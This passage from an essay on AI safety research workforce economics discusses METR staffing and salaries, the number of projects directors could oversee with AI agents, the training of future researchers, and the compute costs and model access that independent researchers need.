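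The example's 139 directors would be about a fifth of this workforce. The other four-fifths would not necessarily lose their jobs, since the $100 million budget is invented and much safety work doesn't consist of agent projects. Keeping all 620 people busy as directors would take 24,800 projects a year at 40 hours per project, and the agents would cost about $446 million. At 10 hours per project, it would take 99,200 projects and nearly $1.8 billion.

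The largest AI companies could probably afford that, but it is hard to imagine anyone finding 99,200 good questions every year. When experiments cost little, researchers tend to try their second and third ideas too, as Kwa expects. Those ideas will be less valuable on average, and at some point another project won't be worth even a few hours of a director's time.

There is no good count of worthwhile questions, but METR's project list gives a small clue. In spring 2026, METR had about 30 potentially high-value projects and enough staff for only one or two per quarter, so finishing the list would take about four to eight years. If each project were split into 20 smaller investigations, there would be 600 questions, enough to occupy 15 directors for a year. Other organisations have their own lists, and answers usually raise new questions, but 15 is still far below 620.

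### What employers and funders find scarce

METR's chief, Beth Barnes, says the main limit on its growth is people, not money. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview, METR had 35 staff in August and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes said METR could raise the money it needed and that, ideally, it would become many times larger.

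At that salary and 1,600 hours a year, an hour of work costs about $314. Forty hours would cost nearly $12,600, more than two-thirds of what the agents cost in an $18,000 project. This is a good reason to use senior people's time carefully, even when agents are cheap.

The shortage doesn't seem to come from a lack of applicants. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes strong interest from candidates between March and June, and says METR hired excellent researchers, including some from top PhD programmes. It also gave full-time jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors and hired an experienced chief operating officer. Yet its staff had grown by only about four from the 31 counted in 2025. Either few applicants meet METR's standard, or the existing staff can't absorb new people quickly. A high salary mainly helps with the first problem.

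METR seems to have plenty of work. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes describing METR, other independent organisations and companies' safety teams as badly under-resourced for the pace of AI development. METR was struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments requested. Many of these tasks have to be repeated for each new model, so they don't run out the way a list of research questions might.

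Africa's advice goes a little beyond funding senior judgement over implementation. It recommends grants for open-ended technical work and for formalising vague questions. Africa's own team should concentrate on formalisation and strategy, and build tools to hand routine execution to AI. Africa also suggests hiring people who can organise large groups, to coordinate the agents. It recommends, with low confidence, hiring many people with good taste.

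The people Africa consulted did not all agree about what was scarce. Africa reports that Greenblatt saw taste as the main bottleneck but also thought the shortage of smart people who could carry out research was important. That was in March, and agents have improved since, but a funder who cut all support for implementation could still lose people who are good at the small decisions that make an experiment valid.

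Africa and Todd disagree less than they seem to. Todd guesses that entry-level white-collar jobs will suffer while more people manage AI agents, so a field could employ more people in total and still have fewer openings for beginners. Africa's advice makes sense if the field mostly needs better questions. Todd's more hopeful case also requires enough projects to keep the new managers busy, and the staffing estimate shows that there may not be enough.

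### Where the next directors would come from

If employers hire only people who can already direct research, they may eventually have nobody to replace those people. Tom Cunningham, a METR economist who took part in Kwa's exercise, used the phrase "Only the senior survive" to describe his expectation that less experienced staff would struggle to contribute when strong AI is available.

The field could need more trainees than it has directors. If there are 139 directors and each stays for ten years, about 14 leave each year. If training takes four years and one trainee in three becomes a director, replacing them means taking on about 42 trainees a year and having around 170 in training at any time. An employer might support these trainees if they also did useful work, but is much less likely to if agents can do that work more cheaply.

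*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) explains why employers may provide too little of this training. In Ide's model, beginners learn hard-to-explain skills by working alongside experts, and accept lower pay in return. But wages can't fall below zero, and beginners can't borrow against future earnings. If a machine takes over their work, they have nothing left to offer the best experts, even when the training would be worth far more to the beginners than it costs.

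Automation can cause harm even if the number of junior jobs doesn't fall. Some beginners may work under weaker experts instead of the best ones. Output rises at first because the machines are productive, but the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would have been. Ide finds that the long-term loss can outweigh the early gain.

Automation can also help in this model. If it saves the best experts enough time to run many more projects, they may take on more beginners in total, even though each project needs fewer. New tasks that require junior labour help too. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, since junior workers have done relatively badly in occupations more exposed to AI. But there is little direct evidence on whether those workers have ended up with worse mentors. The model assumes that beginners acquire exactly their mentor's level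 of skill, so it leaves out anything they learn from reading, practice or AI itself.

For alignment, this suggests that funders should look at how many newcomers work with excellent researchers, not just how many junior posts exist. A fellowship that pays only the newcomer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the mentor still gives up time. Funders could pay for that time too. They could also give juniors some of the new checking work, such as reading benchmark examples, planting errors for reviewers to find, and auditing a sample of write-ups that AI reviewers passed. The field needs people to do this work anyway, and it gives juniors practice in judging research.

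How much the field should spend on training successors depends on how long people will direct research. Someone who starts a four-year training path today will finish too late if AI takes over that work in three years. But if people are still needed in ten years, a field that stopped training them in 2026 would be seriously short of them. Shorter training and skills that are useful elsewhere would reduce the harm from guessing wrong.

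### Who gains and who can afford to take part

In Ide and Talamàs's model, the person whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's always loses, because the AI is a cheap substitute for them. In alignment research, that probably describes people hired mainly to implement experiments that someone else designed. Senior researchers who can frame questions and find faults that agents miss have the most to gain. People with little technical knowledge can also gain if the AI is good enough. For example, a psychologist with a good idea for testing manipulation may no longer need a programmer, though they will still need someone who can tell whether the experiment worked.

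These gains also depend on access to computing power. At 40 hours per project, a full-time director can handle 40 projects a year. If agents cost $18,000 per project, the director needs $720,000 a year for them, well above METR's highest advertised salary. If automated review cuts the time to 10 hours, the same person can handle 160 projects, at a cost of $2.9 million. A director hired by a university without this kind of budget will have very few projects to work on.

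Research on small open models is much cheaper. Running five agents for two days, as Chen and colleagues did, costs under $1,000, not counting processors. A small grant could pay for dozens of projects like this. Anthropic has also released the test environment, datasets and baselines from its April study, so outside groups don't have to build everything themselves.

The most advanced models are harder to study from outside, even for a well-funded organisation. Kwa's sketch allows 10 days for a company to provide access to an unreleased model and another 14 for it to review the findings before publication. METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies, but they give it a significant amount of free access to their models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and one of its researchers spent several weeks working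 inside Anthropic.

Few outside groups get that kind of access, and the companies decide who does. A funder who wants more people directing this research independently has to pay for computing power as well as salaries, and may have to help negotiate access to the models. Otherwise, the best-supported jobs will mostly be at the companies whose models most need independent scrutiny.
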